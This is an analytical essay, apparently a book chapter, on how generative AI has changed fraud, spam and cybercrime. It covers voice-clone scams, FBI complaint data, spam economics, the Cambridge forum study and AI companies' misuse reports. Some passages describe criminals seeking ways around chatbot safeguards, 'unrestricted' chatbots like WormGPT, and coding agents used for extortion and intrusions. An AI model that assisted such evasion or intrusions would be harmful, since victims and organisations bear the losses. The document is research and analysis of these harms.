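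NBC Washington was more careful about a similar case, in which a man lost money after a call from someone who sounded to him like his father. Its reporters wrote that they did not know for sure whether the voice had been cloned. James Lee of the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American charity that helps victims, told them that he had heard of the same scam before and that the technology was easy to get. Cloning is therefore possible in this case, but the call would have sounded the same to the victim if a good impersonator had made it.

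People disagree about how common these calls will become. The Identity Theft Resource Center argues in *Artificial Intelligence Makes Voice Cloning Scams More Convincing; Don't Panic* that criminals prefer attacks they can automate, and that cloning scams are hard to automate because the caller has to research each family. It expects businesses and people with obvious wealth to be the likelier victims. But Brian Long, whose company sells training against AI fraud, says in The Standard's *20 minutes of terror AI boosts US voice impersonation scams* that software can now write whole scripts from snippets of audio on social media, so one person with a keyboard can make "an infinite number of attackers".

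The Center's argument was strong in 2023, when software could copy the voice but a person still had to do the rest. It weakens as language models take over the research and the conversation. Long has a commercial interest, but he describes the change that would matter most, which is a fall in the cost of every part of the scam except collecting the money.

There is no good date for when such calls became frequent. David McClellan, who runs the online scam investigation company Social Catfish, told AARP, an American organisation for older people, that his company had not seen "one decent AI scam" before 2024 and had seen a surge in deepfakes from that March, a year after the government's warning. McClellan sells protection against scams and was speaking only of the cases his company saw, so his statement cannot settle the question.

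### What the FBI counted

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) contains the first official American count of complaints that involve AI. The Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where the public reports online crime, received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. Of these, 22,364 complaints (2.2%) were related to AI, with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total).

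| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $145,000 |
| Business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier | 135 | $30.3 million | $224,000 |
| Fake technical or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | $34,000 |
| Romance and confidence fraud, including relatives in trouble | 626 | $19.0 million | $30,000 |
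| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | $18,000 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | $1,700 |
| All AI-related complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | $40,000 |

Investment fraud accounts for $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-related losses. Criminals use chatbots to hold thousands of slightly different conversations at once, and they promote fake investment clubs with videos that use celebrities' faces and voices. Some of the $632 million therefore probably involves cloned voices, but the FBI gives no separate figure for them. Victims of distress scams, the FBI's name for calls that imitate relatives in trouble, reported losing just over $5 million. That is less than 1% of the AI-related losses, though these calls have received a large share of the publicity.

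Companies lost about six times as much to AI-related business email compromise, in only 135 complaints. This fits the Identity Theft Resource Center's expectation about who would suffer most. But with so few complaints, a few large cases could change the total. A single fraud the size of Arup's would nearly have doubled it.

The main weakness of the count is that the FBI treats a complaint as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". A complaint from someone who lost money to a fake company offering an AI trading program could be counted even if the criminals used no AI. The breakdown by type of crime is also incomplete. The FBI allows each complaint only one type, but the types it lists for AI-related complaints add up to about 13,500 complaints and $799 million, and it does not explain the rest.

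Other errors make the count too low, since victims who never suspected AI would not mention it. The FBI points out that investment losses of all kinds exceeded $8 billion and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may have played a part. That may be true, but the gap between $632 million and $8 billion is not evidence for it, because the same gap would appear if most investment fraudsters did not use AI.

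### Why a victim's word is weak evidence

Marie-Helen Maras, a criminologist at John Jay College in New York, reviewed the evidence for UNICRI, the United Nations' crime research institute. In *AI crime*, Maras writes that "we don't really know" how common AI crime is. No standard system records it country by country, so the evidence consists of criminal cases, government announcements and news reports. On calls that seemed to come from relatives, Maras writes only that people *suspected* manipulated audio and that victims *claimed* to have heard their loved ones.

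The caution is justified because grandparents were already paying human callers who pretended to be their grandchildren, mistaking a stranger's voice for a familiar one. A victim's recognising the voice therefore does not show that software produced it. A victim in 2015 would have blamed a good actor or a bad phone line, but a victim in 2025 has read about voice cloning and may blame that instead. Complaints about AI could therefore rise even if criminals had not changed their methods.

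*Hello, It's Me* (2021) shows that people may go along with a cloned voice because of the setting, even if the voice doesn't convince them. Researchers used a synthetic copy of an interviewer's voice in live conversations. No participant showed suspicion at the time, including four who had not been given the excuse that the interviewer had a cold. Afterwards, one said the voice had seemed "pretty weird" but that they had gone along with it because they trusted the researchers. Another said it was obviously fake, but had kept quiet because of experience with other deception studies.

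A better test would compare how many similar people comply with the same script in a cloned voice and in an ordinary one. *It Really Worked!* staged scam calls with familiar cloned voices and trusted phone numbers, but its 14 participants, in seven pairs of relatives or friends, were too few to show how often the trick succeeds. In *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, about 4,100 American adults heard scam recordings by AI voices or people, or read transcripts of them. The AI voices did about as well as the human ones, so most of the persuasion probably comes from the script, and AI mainly replaces the person who used to read it out. However, these were hypothetical calls in a survey, and the voices did not imitate anybody the participants knew.

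### Can people hear the difference?

Listening studies test whether a cloned voice sounds like the person it copies and whether it sounds human, which are separate questions. Barrington and colleagues tested both. They recorded 220 people, cloned each voice with ElevenLabs from two short recordings, and recruited 604 listeners. Some listeners judged whether two clips were of the same person, and others judged whether a single clip was real.

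The clones sounded very much like the people they copied. When listeners heard a real recording and a clone of the same voice, they said about 80% of the time that the speaker was the same. For two real recordings of different people with similar voices, the typical listener said so only 11% of the time. Listeners were a little better at noticing that a voice was artificial, correctly identifying 61% of the clones and 67% of the real recordings, where guessing would give 50%. Longer clips were easier to judge, so a clone is probably harder to detect in a short, panicked call.

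Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners were even less able to tell clones from real voices. Fifty listeners labelled 58% of clones and 62% of real voices as human, a gap that could easily be chance. When the researchers repeated the test and added voices that the software had invented, listeners labelled 70% of clones and 72% of real voices as human, but only 39% of the invented voices, so copying a real person helped the software sound human. The researchers had removed breaths, hesitations and obvious faults from all the recordings, which probably made the task harder.

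Studies differ on how well people can tell cloned or synthetic voices from real ones. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people about 138 speech systems. Participants recognised 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9% in a 2021 study, although the technology had improved a great deal. But they recognised only 64.1% of the genuine recordings, down from 72.7%. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used scripts based on real kinds of scam call, and participants were right only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. That study had only 22 participants and 16 clips, in the voices of two real and two artificial speakers, so its exact figure is unreliable.

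People have become more likely to mistake a real voice for an artificial one. In the scam study, most participants thought that five of the eight human recordings were AI. If victims make the same mistake on calls, some of the complaints that mention AI in the FBI's figures involved a human voice.

None of the large tests used the voices of listeners' own families. Lavan and colleagues note that people react differently to clones of voices they know, depending on how close the copy is. A mother might notice errors that a stranger would miss, or panic might stop her from listening for them. Training does not look promising so far. Participants in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* improved over successive rounds, but *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses without making them better at telling the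 voices apart. Companies and families are safer checking a caller's identity another way, such as by calling back on a known number.

### Which misuse came first, and why

The answer changes with the meaning of "first" and with the release from which a forecaster starts counting.

| Meaning of "first" | Starting from the early commercial software | Starting from ElevenLabs' launch in January 2023 |
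|---|---|---|
| First documented case | Fraud on the energy company in March 2019, if AI was used | Celebrity clips on 4chan, six days after the launch |
| Misuse at scale | No reliable count | Celebrity clips, if a flooded forum counts. Fraud has an official count only for 2025 |
| First large loss | Fraud, either $243,000 in 2019 or the $35 million request in 2020 | Fraud, $25 million from Arup, though nobody has said which software the criminals used |

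Fraud was probably the first documented misuse of voice cloning and certainly the first to cause large losses, but it was probably not the first misuse to become common once anyone could clone a voice. The early software was not secret, since The Wall Street Journal quoted a security expert who said that using it did not take a doctorate in mathematics. But it took enough effort that people were more likely to use it to steal a quarter of a million dollars than to make a joke.

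The most useful element for forecasting was the motivated offender, and in particular the number of people for whom an offence had just become worth the effort. A forecaster in January 2023 could have seen that 4chan's users already enjoyed making celebrities appear to say and do offensive things, and that the new service cost them almost nothing. The 2019 fraud would have been a misleading precedent because it involved a tool that few people used.

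Target suitability explains the size of the losses better than the order in which the misuses appeared. Celebrities and chief executives both have plenty of public recordings, so access to a voice did not determine whether pranks or fraud came first. The value of the target did, but only while the cost of cloning was high. As a form of guardianship, human hearing protected people poorly against every kind of misuse, so it could not affect the order. But a fraudster also had to get past whoever controlled the money, and in 2019 a missing reimbursement and an Austrian phone number were enough to stop the second payment. Trolls faced no such check, which probably gave them a head start after the launch.

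## Was spam the first misuse of text generators?

The trolls who used ElevenLabs lost nothing if a clip failed. Spammers are in much the same position, since they can fail millions of times for every sale. A program that writes fluent text for almost nothing therefore seems likely to help spammers before other offenders. Unwanted text did appear within days of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but the first well-known cases were answers to programming questions and, a few weeks later, short stories, rather than emails.

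Text generators existed before ChatGPT, and OpenAI had already caught people using GPT-3, an earlier model, to promote dubious medical products. ChatGPT's release is still the better starting point for a forecast because it brought text generation to the general public.

### What a spam campaign earned

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured spam's earnings by interfering with a real operation, the Storm botnet. A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. Storm's machines collected their instructions through intermediaries, so the researchers ran eight of these and changed the links in some of the outgoing emails. Anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy, which recorded attempts to buy something.

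| Stage | Number | Share of emails sent |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent over 26 days | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Emails that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 buyers would have paid $2,731.88 in total, or about $98 each. Each sale took 12.4 million emails. The researchers turned buyers away at the checkout, so they could not tell whether every purchase would have gone through.

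Sending spam through someone else's botnet reportedly cost just under $80 per million emails, so this campaign would have cost an outside customer almost $28,000. Online pharmacies paid 40% to 50% of each sale to whoever brought in the buyer, so the customer would have earned at most $1,366. In terms of the expected gain formula, a million emails would have brought in at most $3.93 and cost $80. To break even, the customer would have needed to pay about one-twentieth of that price.

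Storm kept sending pharmacy spam anyway. Kanich and colleagues suggested that its owners were running the campaign themselves and paying for little more than two or three good programmers. The researchers handled only about 1.5% of the botnet's traffic and estimated that the whole campaign took in about $7,000 a day. They warned others not to apply these rates to different campaigns.

### What cheaper text changes

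Cheaper writing would have done little for Storm. Its software filled in templates with words from lists, so the text already cost almost nothing, and the main expense was delivery. Writing a separate email for each recipient would have made the campaign much less profitable. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes how researchers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write more than 600 personalised phishing emails to British Members of Parliament, each for a fraction of a cent. Even at a tenth of a cent each, a million emails would cost $1,000, about 250 times what a million Storm emails earned. A bulk spammer does better to have a model write a few good versions and send each one to everybody.

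The saving is much larger where a person used to have to write each attempt. If failure brings no penalty, an attempt is worth making when its chance of success is greater than c ÷ V, the cost divided by the reward. Suppose a magazine pays $400 for a story, and a writer who values their time at $10 an hour needs 20 hours to write one. The story costs the writer $200, so it needs a 50% chance of acceptance to be worth writing for the money. Three minutes with a chatbot costs 50 cents at the same rate, so one acceptance in 800 is enough to break even.

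Text generators therefore first help with offences that are worthwhile even if almost every attempt fails, much as easy voice cloning first helped with pranks. The offender must also be able to keep trying. Someone submitting bad stories can do this because an editor who rejects one still has to look at the next, but a failed attempt to deceive a finance office puts its staff on guard.

### Programming answers and short stories

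Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Spiria's *ChatGPT temporarily banned on Stack Overflow* (2022) reported that by 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release, the site's moderators had temporarily banned answers written with it. Users had posted thousands of these answers. Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quotes the moderators' objection that the answers were too often wrong. The answers also looked plausible, so someone who knew the subject had to read each one closely, according to The Decoder's *Stack Overflow bans ChatGPT posts for incorrect content*.

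Nobody paid these users. Stack Overflow awards points when other people upvote an answer, and those points may have been enough of a reward once an answer took seconds to produce. Some users probably thought they were helping.

Money played a larger part at Clarkesworld, an American science fiction magazine that pays for stories and accepted them all year round. In *A Concerning Trend*, its editor, Neil Clarke (2023), wrote that people had been sending him plagiarised stories since early in the pandemic. At first they replaced the author's name, and later they used software to disguise the wording. One complained about being banned: "But I really need the money." Such submissions were few until chatbots gave the senders a better tool.

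Clarkesworld banned fewer than 25 people a month before October 2022, 50 in December and just under 120 in January 2023, according to Fast Company Middle East. By the middle of February, 38% of the month's submissions had led to bans. The magazine stopped taking submissions on 20 February, 82 days after ChatGPT's release. It had received about 500 machine-written stories and 700 genuine ones that month, according to NPR Illinois' *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (2023).

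Other magazines' experience fits what Cohen and Felson wrote about value and access. Neil Clarke heard from other editors that the flood was worst at well-known magazines that were always open, paid well and were recommended by websites about writing for money. Strange Horizons, which limited when writers could send stories, had seen no big spike when Clarkesworld closed to submissions. But limiting submission periods did not give lasting protection. Uncanny Magazine's *The Uncanny Valley* describes a later two-week window that drew 2,800 stories, and the magazine's editors blame AI for much of the total.

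The same calculation applies to books and web pages. Content farms, websites that publish masses of cheap articles to earn advertising money, need only a few visitors to repay the cost of generating a page. In September 2023, Amazon limited people who self-publish e-books to three new titles a day.

### AkiraBot

Established spammers took up the technology more slowly than these newcomers. The security company SentinelOne traced one spam program, AkiraBot, back to September 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT's release. According to SentinelOne's *AkiraBot*, the program copies text from a small business's website, has an OpenAI model write a message that mentions the business, and posts it through the site's contact form or customer chat. The messages advertise a service that promises a higher Google ranking for about $30 a month. 404 Media's *Scammers Used OpenAI to Flood the Web with SEO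 Spam* calls the service a scam.

AkiraBot's logs show that it targeted more than 420,000 sites and got a message through to at least 80,000. Each customer is worth much more than one of Storm's, so AkiraBot's operators can afford a separate text for each site. If each successful message cost a cent (an invented figure), 80,000 would cost $800. The operators would recover this if 27 businesses, or about one in 3,000 of those reached, paid for one month. Storm's operators made one sale per 12.4 million emails.

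AkiraBot's operators had previously advertised the same services with fixed templates, which filters can easily recognise. AI helped them by making every message different, but they still put most of their effort into getting past CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to tell people from programs, and hiding where their traffic came from. OpenAI was a manager in this case, because the program needed its service for every message. Every version of the program used one of the same two access keys, so disabling both would have stopped it from writing new messages, at least until the operators got others. OpenAI disabled the key involved after SentinelOne shared its research.

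### How much spam a machine writes

The best measurement of AI use in email comes from researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, who worked with the security company Barracuda to study unwanted and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) describes it as the first academic study to quantify AI's role in spam and phishing. The researchers trained software to recognise AI-written text. They assumed that people had written all the emails sent before ChatGPT's release, so they could estimate how often the software mistook human writing for AI writing by checking how many of those emails it labelled as AI-written (KBI Media, *New Research Finds 51% Of Spam Emails Are Now Generated Through AI*).

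The share of AI-written emails rose steadily after the release. By April 2025, AI wrote 51% of spam but only 14% of business email compromise messages, according to ITdaily's *AI generates half of all spam in your inbox*. A fraudulent payment request is short and can be worth a lot of money, so the effort of writing one was never much of an obstacle.

These figures are shares, so they do not show that the amount of spam grew. Columbia University's page on the study reports that attackers use models to polish their emails and write several versions of the same message. Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, adds that they compare versions to see which works better. One would expect this from the Storm figures. Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, does not think AI-written spam is worth worrying about as long as it is only text.

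The software's error rate may have changed since 2022, because human spammers may now imitate the style of AI text. The software also can't easily distinguish an email that a model wrote from one that a person wrote and a model corrected, so the 51% is best understood as the share of spam that a model wrote or edited. The estimate for phishing is even weaker, because business email compromise is only one kind of phishing.

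### Unwanted but lawful text

The harm from the wrong answers posted to Stack Overflow and the bad stories sent to Clarkesworld was the time it took to read them, and it occurred even if nobody believed or accepted them. Posting a wrong answer or submitting a bad story is not a crime. Lying about having written the story might be fraud, but an editor who has rejected it has no reason to report it to the police. A forecaster who listed only crimes would therefore have missed both kinds of misuse.

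Academic journals show how hard it is to separate this harm from legitimate use. DSHR's Blog (2026) reproduces an analysis of submissions to *Organization Science*, a management journal, that used software to estimate how much of each manuscript AI had written. The software classed nearly all manuscripts from before ChatGPT as human-written, but by February 2026 most showed some use of AI. Total submissions had risen by 42%, and the extra ones relied heavily on AI. Some of these may report good research by people who write poor English, and the journal may welcome them, but its editors still have more manuscripts to handle.

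Growth in submissions alone is poor evidence of AI use. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News* (2026), submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were up 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 a quarter in 2025, and up 20% at journals that had received over 1,500. The article notes that this difference proves nothing by itself. Smaller journals are generally less selective, so they may attract people with generated papers, but they may also be growing for ordinary reasons.

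### Did crime jump when ChatGPT came out?

Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, looked for an effect on crime with an interrupted time series, a method that compares a trend before and after an event. They used two websites where people report abuse. AbuseIPDB collects the IP addresses (the numbers that identify connections to the internet) behind attacks and spam, and Chainabuse collects cryptocurrency scams. For each site they fitted this equation to the weekly number of reports:

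reports = β₀ + β₁ × weeks since the start + β₂ × release + β₃ × weeks since the release + error

"Release" is 0 before 30 November 2022 and 1 afterwards. β₀ is the starting level and β₁ the trend before the release. β₂ measures any sudden jump at the release, and β₃ measures how much the trend changed afterwards.

| | AbuseIPDB | Chainabuse |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2022 to October 2023 | January 2021 to October 2023 |
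| Total reports | 464,190,074 | 281,115 |
| Trend before the release (β₁), per week | +14,110 | +4.2 |
| Jump at the release (β₂) | +1,120,000 | +722 |
| Change in trend (β₃), per week | −16,670 | +10.2 |

Weekly AbuseIPDB reports jumped by 1.12 million, an increase of 24% over the roughly 4.6 million that the equation gives for just before the release. Chainabuse reports jumped by about 76%. Both jumps are statistically significant, and the Chainabuse result remained so after Luu and Samuel allowed for changes in the price of bitcoin, since a higher price might attract more scammers. The change in trend at AbuseIPDB could be due to chance.

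The weakness is the single cut-off date. The estimated effect of the release includes the effect of anything else that changed at about the same time and lasted. FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, which left many customers anxious about their money and gave scammers a new story to tell them. Controlling for the price of bitcoin removes only part of that effect. A rise that began somewhat before or after the release could also show up as a jump on 30 November, because the equation allows a break only on that date.

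The data are counts of reports, so they also depend on who is reporting. Security software can send reports to AbuseIPDB automatically, so the total would rise if a few large companies connected their systems, even without additional attacks.

The timing is also suspicious. If ChatGPT caused the sudden increase of more than a million reports a week, criminals must have begun using it on a huge scale almost immediately. Yet spammers, who had an obvious use for it, took more than two years to reach 51%. Many reported IP addresses belong to machines that guess passwords or probe for weak points, and a chatbot's prose does little to help with that.

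Repeating the analysis with each of the other weeks as the cut-off would show whether 30 November stands out. A second test would compare abuse that depends on writing, such as scam emails, with abuse that does not. If both jumped equally, the cause would probably be something other than text generators. Without these tests, the study is good evidence that reports rose around the end of 2022 but weak evidence that AI was the reason.

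### Filters coped better than readers

Email filters seem to have remained effective. In 2008, Gmail let only about one in 15,000 of Storm's pharmacy emails into test inboxes set up by Kanich and colleagues, and Hotmail let in none. More recently, Google has put its detection rate at 99.9%, according to *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025). Filters can also catch AI-written emails. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* describes a filter trained only on ordinary phishing and legitimate emails. On 333 AI-written phishing emails, it scored 91% on a measure that combines how many it catches with how often its warnings are right.

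Using a language model to improve the wording also doesn't hide other signs of spam, such as which computer sent the message. Of the Storm machines that reported deliveries, 81% appeared on a public list of computers known to send spam. Among those listed only after they received their instructions, half were listed within an hour and a half. AkiraBot avoided this problem by sending its traffic through many other machines and targeting contact forms, which are often less well protected than email.

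The guardians that generated text overwhelmed were people who read for a living or as volunteers. The formula in the first section treats G, the chance that a capable guardian is present, as fixed, but a reader can check only so much in a day. Suppose that Stack Overflow's moderators could check 100 suspicious answers a day. If the number arriving rose from 80 a day to 180, a little more than double, the number getting past them would rise from 0 to 80. Making text easier to generate therefore both increases the number of attempts and lowers G.

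Clarkesworld recovered by changing how it sorted submissions. Since reopening in March 2023, it has used software written by Neil Clarke to move suspicious stories into a separate queue, so that a flood of them no longer delays everyone else's. Clarke reads that queue himself because the software makes mistakes, and the magazine has published some stories that the software had wrongly diverted. The system has coped with worse surges than the one that closed the magazine. Clarkesworld received 14,805 stories in 2025, not counting the generated ones that led to bans (Clarke, 2026, *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*).

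The guardian lag at Clarkesworld was therefore about three to four months. The protection has added substantially to the editor's work, and he has to keep changing the software as the patterns in generated stories change. Suspicious stories that he could not prove were generated increased by about 130 a month in 2025, which accounts for the whole rise in submissions.

Stack Overflow banned AI-written answers within five days, but a ban does not help moderators recognise them. A penalty may do more. arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, now bans authors for a year if a paper contains clear proof that they did not check AI-written text, such as references that do not exist (FlowingData, 2026). After that, they can post only papers that a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted. This raises L, the size of the penalty in the expected gain formula, for people who had been risking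 nothing. The penalty works only on authors who need to use the site again and cannot easily return under another name.

Search engines are the main defense against content farms, since a page that nobody finds earns nothing. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well this defense has worked, because counts of generated pages do not show how many people read them. Google also adds its own generated text to search results. In the spring of 2025, searches about Clarkesworld returned an AI-written summary with the false claim that the magazine publishes AI-generated stories. The summary was still there after more than a month of complaints.

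## Does the pattern hold for coding assistants and AI agents?

Deepfakes, voice clones and generated text are a weak test of routine activity theory, because anyone who knows how those cases turned out can adjust the theory to fit them. Coding assistants and AI agents are newer and do different work. A coding assistant writes and corrects software from a user's description. An agent carries out a series of steps by itself, such as running a program, reading the result and trying again. Some people now build whole programs by describing them in ordinary language and barely looking at the code, which they call vibe coding. Policymakers have worried that such tools would let beginners commit crimes that used to take years of practice.

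### What the theory predicts

The expected gain formula suggests that people who already make thousands of attempts, such as those who run networks of fake social media accounts, would benefit before beginners, because an AI tool saves them the most money. They have the accounts, the audience and a way to collect money, and a failed post costs them almost nothing. They are therefore likely to adopt the tools first, and to use them for the dullest part of their work.

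Beginners gain less, because writing code is seldom their main obstacle. They can download ready-made programs or rent what they need from other criminals, an arrangement researchers call cybercrime-as-a-service. For years, people have been able to pay someone else to knock a website offline. An assistant that helps beginners write their own tools saves them little, and they still have to find victims, get paid and avoid the police.

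This prediction depends on knowing how criminals worked before the release. A forecaster who thought programming skill was the main obstacle would use the same theory to predict a wave of new offenders. The prediction therefore tests both the theory and the forecaster's knowledge of crime.

### How the Cambridge study worked

The broadest evidence comes from a project led from the University of Cambridge. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a database of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels for threads containing words such as "LLM", "Claude" and "vibe coding". They kept the 97,895 threads that began between 1 November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025.

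The total counts some threads that aren't about AI crime, because the search terms included everyday words such as "model" and "prompt", and many forum threads have nothing to do with crime. Software grouped the threads into 122 subjects, and the researchers picked out 11 that concerned AI. None of the 11 had more than 100 new threads in any month.

Nobody could read all the threads, so the researchers drew three samples.

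| How they chose the threads | Number |
|---|---|
| At random, spread across forums and dates | 300 |
| At random, spread across the subjects the software had found | 300 |
| Every thread that a language model labelled as related to AI coding or hacking | 2,603 |

Two researchers read these 3,203 threads, noted the themes, and grouped them into broader ones. One of them also read more than 20,000 other discussions and spent about five hours on the forums' own pages.

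The threads that the language model picked were longer and more detailed, but using them without the other samples would have made AI coding look much more common than it was. About a fifth of the threads it picked were irrelevant, and its finer labels, such as whether AI had helped someone overcome an obstacle, were almost always wrong. The grouping software could not assign a subject to 43.7% of the threads on six boards devoted to AI.

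### Who used AI on the forums

Forum users mainly used AI in schemes they had already automated. One was search-ranking fraud, in which people push content farms up Google's results to earn advertising money. From 2024 they complained that their earnings were falling because people were asking chatbots instead of searching and Google was showing AI summaries above its results. Many responded by using language models to produce more pages, making up for a smaller return on each page with volume, as spammers do. They still did a lot of editing by hand, because Google could rank careless pages as low quality.

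Social media bots and romance scams followed the same course. Romance scammers had long relied on prepared pictures, videos and replies. Some now used AI to hold more conversations at once, and others to be more convincing to a few victims. In early 2025 one user described answering messages in a cloned voice, which he said helped people trust him. Others thought victims could spot a chatbot by asking it something complicated. Few people made a steady living this way. One user guessed that 4,995 of 5,000 forum members who tried to copy a successful AI-generated influencer would fail.

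Beginners got little out of the tools. From 2023, sellers advertised chatbots supposedly built for criminals, the best known being WormGPT. People discussing these chatbots mostly asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking, and complained that the chatbots could not write working code without expert help. The people behind one product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of a beginner using one successfully, either to learn or to build a tool.

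Skilled users found ordinary chatbots helpful for everyday programming, often in their day jobs or hobbies. One spent an hour trying scripts from the internet to sort his email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked at once. Users said that people had to understand code to notice the AI's mistakes. When someone posted a recipe for disguising malicious software with a chatbot's help, a more experienced member replied that criminals like that would make a security analyst's job very easy. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new security flaw, and almost no discussion of agents that could run the administrative side of a criminal business.

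Developers' safeguards also seem to have limited misuse. After late 2024, users complained that ways around chatbots' restrictions were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues concluded that even safeguards people can evade add enough trouble to keep misuse from growing, and suggested measuring that trouble by tracking the prices of evasion services.

A lack of forum posts about a misuse is weak evidence that it isn't happening, because someone with a profitable method has good reason to keep quiet. The researchers reply that a working method would bring its owner customers and status, and that users did share methods for search-ranking fraud. This is convincing for tools that people can sell, but less so for a method that loses its value once others know about it.

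### What changed in January 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and read a further sample of 575. From January, many forum users began writing software with Anthropic's model Claude, at about the same time as programmers in legitimate companies. Criminals mostly used it for the general software that any online business needs, and newcomers still complained that they could not get useful results. Many people announced that they had finished a program with AI and then complained that nobody would buy it.

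Forum members also discussed using agents, mainly to handle dull administrative tasks and run bots, as the theory predicts. Fraudsters also began selling other members fake access to Claude. The language model selected 548 of the threads in the new sample, and its selection had exaggerated the share of AI coding in the earlier data, so the change may be smaller than it looks. But a separate count of threads mentioning Claude also rose rapidly in early 2026, which supports the finding.

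AI may affect crime more by changing who needs money. Users reported that freelance programming work was becoming scarce and software prices were falling. Hughes and colleagues suggest that layoffs could push skilled programmers into fraud, and that this might be AI's most important effect on cybercrime. Routine activity theory would not predict this because it takes offenders' inclinations as given.

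### Cybercrime as a business

Hughes and colleagues explained their findings with a different theory. In the 2021 paper *Silicon Den*, Ross Anderson, Richard Clayton, Rainer Böhme and Ben Collier argued that cybercriminals behave much like the founders of small technology companies, and that each new kind of cybercrime passes through six stages. Collier is also one of the forum study's three authors. The examples below apply the stages to the forums' search-ranking schemes.

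| Stage | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Something makes the scheme possible | Advertisers pay for visits to almost any page |
| Barriers to entry | Newcomers need certain skills or resources | Ready-made website templates had already lowered these |
| Pathways to scale | Offenders look for ways to grow | Language models write pages in bulk |
| Bottlenecks | Some step holds growth back | People still edit the pages by hand |
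| Absent or frustrated defenders | Nobody stops the scheme effectively | Google penalises some generated pages and misses others |
| Saturation | Competition sets a limit | More pages compete for fewer visitors |

Much of this overlaps with routine activity theory, since a defender is a kind of guardian. The main differences concern bottlenecks and saturation. If getting paid is the slow step in a crime, cheaper software will not produce much more of it. And if offenders compete for the same victims, crime does not rise in proportion to their number.

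Suppose a romance scam works on 1,000 people a month, who lose $500 each. A hundred scammers would earn $5,000 a month each, but 500 would earn only $1,000 each. The simple formula O × T × (1 − G) implies that five times as many offenders would commit five times as many crimes. In the business model, the total loss stays at $500,000 a month, and some newcomers give up.

The forum evidence on profit-seeking crime fits the business model better. Romance scammers complained that victims had become warier and that some lonely people now preferred to talk to a chatbot. Sellers of generated web pages complained of shrinking returns. The model also predicts that new criminal methods will take a long time to mature, which matches how slowly established spammers adopted text generators.

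The business model fits sexual deepfakes much less well. One person's fake picture does not leave fewer photographs for the next person, so there is no obvious point at which competition would stop the abuse. The flood of Grok images in January 2026 also grew within days. Hughes and colleagues themselves consider AI harassment a more urgent problem than traditional cybercrime. A forecaster should probably use the business model for fraud and the simpler multiplication for harassment.

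### What the AI companies have reported

The Cambridge study covers forums that anyone can join, so professional gangs and government hackers are unlikely to discuss their work there. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that some communities may have moved to services such as Telegram and Discord. AI companies can observe some of the people the study misses, because those people use their products.

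However, companies choose which cases to publish, and they may want to appear vigilant or to show how capable their models are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. Companies also see little of what happens outside their own service, including what criminals do with downloaded models.

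Several of the published cases involve extortion. HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware* describes one that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which criminals used Anthropic's coding agent against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. In 2026, Anthropic reported on suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group already known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. In one case, they used AI agents for nearly all of the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

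Spies have used the tools as well. Anthropic linked one Russian-speaking operator to a known state hacking group. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used AI at every stage, including to sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. In another case, Chinese-speaking operators targeted about 50 organisations. Two of them were computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. A single subscriber, probably a consultant, used Claude to build a surveillance system covering some 25 million SIM cards for Mali's intelligence service, so the offender's customer was the state, which people normally rely on as a guardian.

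Outside hacking, the reports look much more like the forum study. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted young Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted them, then human workers using ChatGPT took over. The scammers also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and to write daily reports on how much each victim might still pay. Their messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. It thought targeted advertisements had played a large part in drawing people in.

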